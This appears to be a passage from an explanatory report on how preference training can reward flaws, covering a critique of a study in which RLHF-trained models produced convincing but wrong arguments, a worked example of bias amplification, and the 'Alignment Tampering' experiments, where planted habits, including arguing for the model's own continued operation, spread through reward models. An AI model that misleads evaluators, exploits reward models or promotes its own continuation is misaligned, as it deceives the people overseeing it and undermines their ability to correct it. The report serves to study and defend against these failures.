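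In correspondence with Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended the setup as a deliberate imitation of weak supervision. They argued that raters with little time can't check a long article, and that judges in earlier research couldn't read the whole story either. They added that common training software also shortens long inputs, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues answered that the judges in the earlier research had other help, and that the paper doesn't mention the missing text.

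The defense is stronger for the reward model than for the policy. A reward model without the passage roughly imitates a hurried reader, though the evaluators in this study had more to go on, with the passage and three minutes. Hiding the passage from the policy removes information it needs to answer correctly, which developers would normally try to avoid, and doesn't imitate any weakness of a rater.

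However, the critique doesn't show that the corrected training leaves raters unharmed. Chandna and colleagues ran no human study, so we don't know how convincing people would find the 28% of answers that were still wrong. If evaluators approved 70.2% of them, the highest false-positive rate in the original experiment, wrong but approved answers would make up about 20% of all outputs. The share would be about 24% for a model that is correct 49% of the time if evaluators approved 46.7% of its wrong answers. The total would be lower after the corrected training because the model makes fewer errors, even though evaluators would approve a larger share of them.

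They also didn't repeat the experiment with verdicts on single answers, although that reward model had the same blind spot. For programming, they found that the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They didn't retrain the programming model, so we can't say how much of the effect this explains. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and object only to using these results to measure how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

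The human results are still informative because the evaluators did have the passage and could, in principle, have checked the arguments against it. Training on a reward learned from comparisons nonetheless produced arguments that misled them. This is exploitation as defined earlier, since approval rose and correctness didn't. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens when the policy has a fair chance to give correct answers.

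### A flaw that comes with better writing

Wen and colleagues' evaluators missed errors they had been asked to find. Comparisons can also reinforce a flaw that raters notice, because the flawed output may be better in some other way.

Suppose a policy writes two kinds of answers to medical questions. One kind is plain and accurate. The other is much better written but includes an unsupported claim. Raters prefer the well-written answer in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its lead in approval is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This number is the sum of two effects, one from the writing and one from the claim. The table shows three pairs of effects that give this sum.

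| Raters' reaction to the claim | Effect of the writing | Effect of the claim | Wins against the plain answer | Wins against an equally well-written answer without the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They dislike it | +0.80 | −0.39 | 60% | 40% |
| They don't notice it | +0.41 | 0 | 60% | 50% |
| They like it | +0.11 | +0.30 | 60% | 57% |

About 100 comparisons of the two original kinds are enough to show, at two standard errors, that raters prefer the well-written answer. A thousand would determine its lead to within about 0.06, and a million to within 0.002. But each choice depends only on the sum of the effects of the writing and the claim, so all three explanations would fit equally well even after a million comparisons. A choice that goes 60 to 40 carries at most about 0.03 bits of information, none of it about how the lead divides between the writing and the claim.

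As the last column of the table shows, about 100 answers are enough to distinguish dislike from indifference if raters also compare well-written answers with and without the claim. The trainer therefore needs different pairs rather than more of the same. If raters don't notice the claim, they split evenly on these pairs, and comparisons give the trainer no reason to remove the claim, however it chooses the pairs.

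Training can greatly amplify this modest lead. With the usual penalty on divergence from the starting model, weighted by β, the best policy multiplies the odds of each output by exp(reward/β). For a lead of 0.41 and β = 0.1, the odds of the flawed answer rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A policy that started by writing the two kinds equally often would end up writing the flawed kind 98% of the time, although the raters would have chosen it only 60% of the time.

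### Alignment Tampering

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Alignment Tampering*. Raters in preference training usually compare the policy's own outputs, so if two features go together in those outputs, they also go together in the dataset, and the labels can't show which of them raters wanted. The mechanism doesn't require intention or awareness of training, although the name suggests a model with a plan.

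The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on good and bad responses to prompts containing the words "can you". The good responses mentioned "AI" repeatedly, whether or not it was relevant, and the bad ones didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model used "AI" in 42.4% of its responses to such prompts and 11.8% of its responses to others.

They then sampled four responses to each of 5,120 prompts from HH-RLHF. GPT-4.1 ranked the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. In 41.2% of pairs, only the preferred response contained the keyword, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Because these labels came from GPT-4.1, the researchers also had 20 people pick the best and worst responses for 1,000 prompts. With their choices, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%, so when exactly one response in a pair had the keyword, people preferred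 it about 96% of the time.

When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 two responses that differed in little besides the keyword "AI", it chose the one without the keyword in 79.4% of cases. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels gave the higher score to the response with "AI" in 76.9% of similar pairs. The reward model had learned the opposite of the labeler's preference about the keyword, as in the first row of the table above.

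Training on these labels with either reinforcement learning or DPO raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19% to 100%. Average response quality also rose, according to GPT-4.1. The reward model wrongly favored the keyword, but the labeler did not, and approval rose together with quality, so this isn't exploitation in the strict sense. The result is better evidence of gaps in what a reward model learns from comparisons than of how easily people are fooled.

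The team repeated the procedure with nine more harmful habits, such as promoting a brand, claiming that one sex is superior, or arguing for the model's own continued operation. For these they used best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. All nine habits became more common as N grew.

Another version of the keyword experiment dropped the trigger phrase, so that good responses contained "AI" whatever the prompt. We can compare its results with a simple baseline. If the software picks a response with the keyword whenever there is one, the share of selected responses containing it is 1 − (1 − 0.454)^N.

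| Responses per prompt, N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the keyword, measured | 45.4% | 65.0% | 81.6% | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| Share if selection always favors the keyword | 45.4% | 70.2% | 91.1% | 99.2% | 100.0% |

Selection favored the keyword almost every time, and it used no new labels as N increased. The same comparisons can therefore produce a little bias or a lot, depending on how hard the developer optimizes against them.

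Even when responses containing "AI" were only slightly better than the others, the share of responses with the keyword rose from 11.0% to 33.2% as N went from 1 to 16. The share didn't rise when quality and keyword were unrelated.

The bias also spread when the researchers removed either half of the mechanism. Four independent reward models that disliked the keyword still selected more responses with it, because almost all of the policy's good responses contained it. The researchers also trained two ordinary models, whose good responses had no special link to the keyword, on the biased dataset. The share of responses with the keyword rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B, but only from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. The dataset therefore passes on some of the bias, but these increases are much smaller, so most of the larger effect probably depends on a policy that can hardly write a good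 response without the keyword.

Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training, though weaker ones surely do. For example, people who write carefully may also tend to write at length, and a model trained on their text would learn both habits. But few natural features correlate with quality as strongly as this keyword did, so the percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for commercial models.

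### Remedies and their cost

Hahm and colleagues tested three reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features. InfoRM compresses each response to the information that predicts the label. RRM adds pairs in which the losing response answers a different prompt, which breaks some accidental links between a response's features and its label. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's, so 0.5 means no improvement.

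| Reward model | Highest share with the keyword | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | above 0.9 |
| RRM | 67% | 0.70 |
| InfoRM | 59% | 0.64 |

The reward models that limited use of the keyword also limited the improvement in quality. Part of this trade-off comes from the design of the experiment. If good responses without the keyword are rare, a reward model that limits the keyword has few good responses left to reinforce. A normal policy writes more good responses without the keyword, so the trade-off should be smaller.

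Collecting new comparisons from the trained policy over five rounds helped in a similar way. In each round, the researchers added labels on the best model's outputs and restarted training. After the first round, nearly all of the new responses contained "AI", so most new pairs had the keyword in both responses, and labels on those pairs did not reward it. By the fifth dataset, the share of pairs in which only the preferred response had the keyword had fallen from 41.2% to 16.9%. The keyword spread much more slowly, but quality also improved more slowly.

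The worked example suggests a more direct remedy, having raters compare responses that differ only in the suspicious feature. Hahm and colleagues wrote 1,000 such pairs, but used them to test reward models, not to train them. A developer would first have to suspect the right feature, which is easier with a repeated keyword than with a subtle political slant.

They also tried to detect the problem without knowing the feature. Their method samples 512 responses to a prompt and checks whether the high-reward and low-reward responses form separate clusters inside the network. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered model and two for an ordinary one. But 56% of the flagged prompts didn't contain the trigger phrase, and the method missed 44% of those that did. A developer could use it to detect that something is wrong with a model, but it isn't reliable for any single prompt.

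### Shares of comparisons, not numbers

In a further test, which comes closest to counting the comparisons needed, Hahm and colleagues mixed pairs in which only the preferred response had the keyword into ordinary HH-RLHF data. These pairs made up 0%, 3% or 5% of the total. At 5%, best-of-N sampling amplified the keyword about as much as it did with the original dataset, where such pairs made up 41%. If the mixed datasets also had 5,120 pairs, 5% would be 256 comparisons.

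However, this experiment varied the share of biased pairs, not the size of the dataset. The keyword rarely appears in ordinary pairs, so 256 biased pairs might have nearly the same effect among 50,000 comparisons as among 5,000, or the larger dataset might dilute them. Wen and colleagues used a single set of 38,716 Arena comparisons and tested people only before and after the model's training. Neither study measured how exploitation grows with the number of comparisons.
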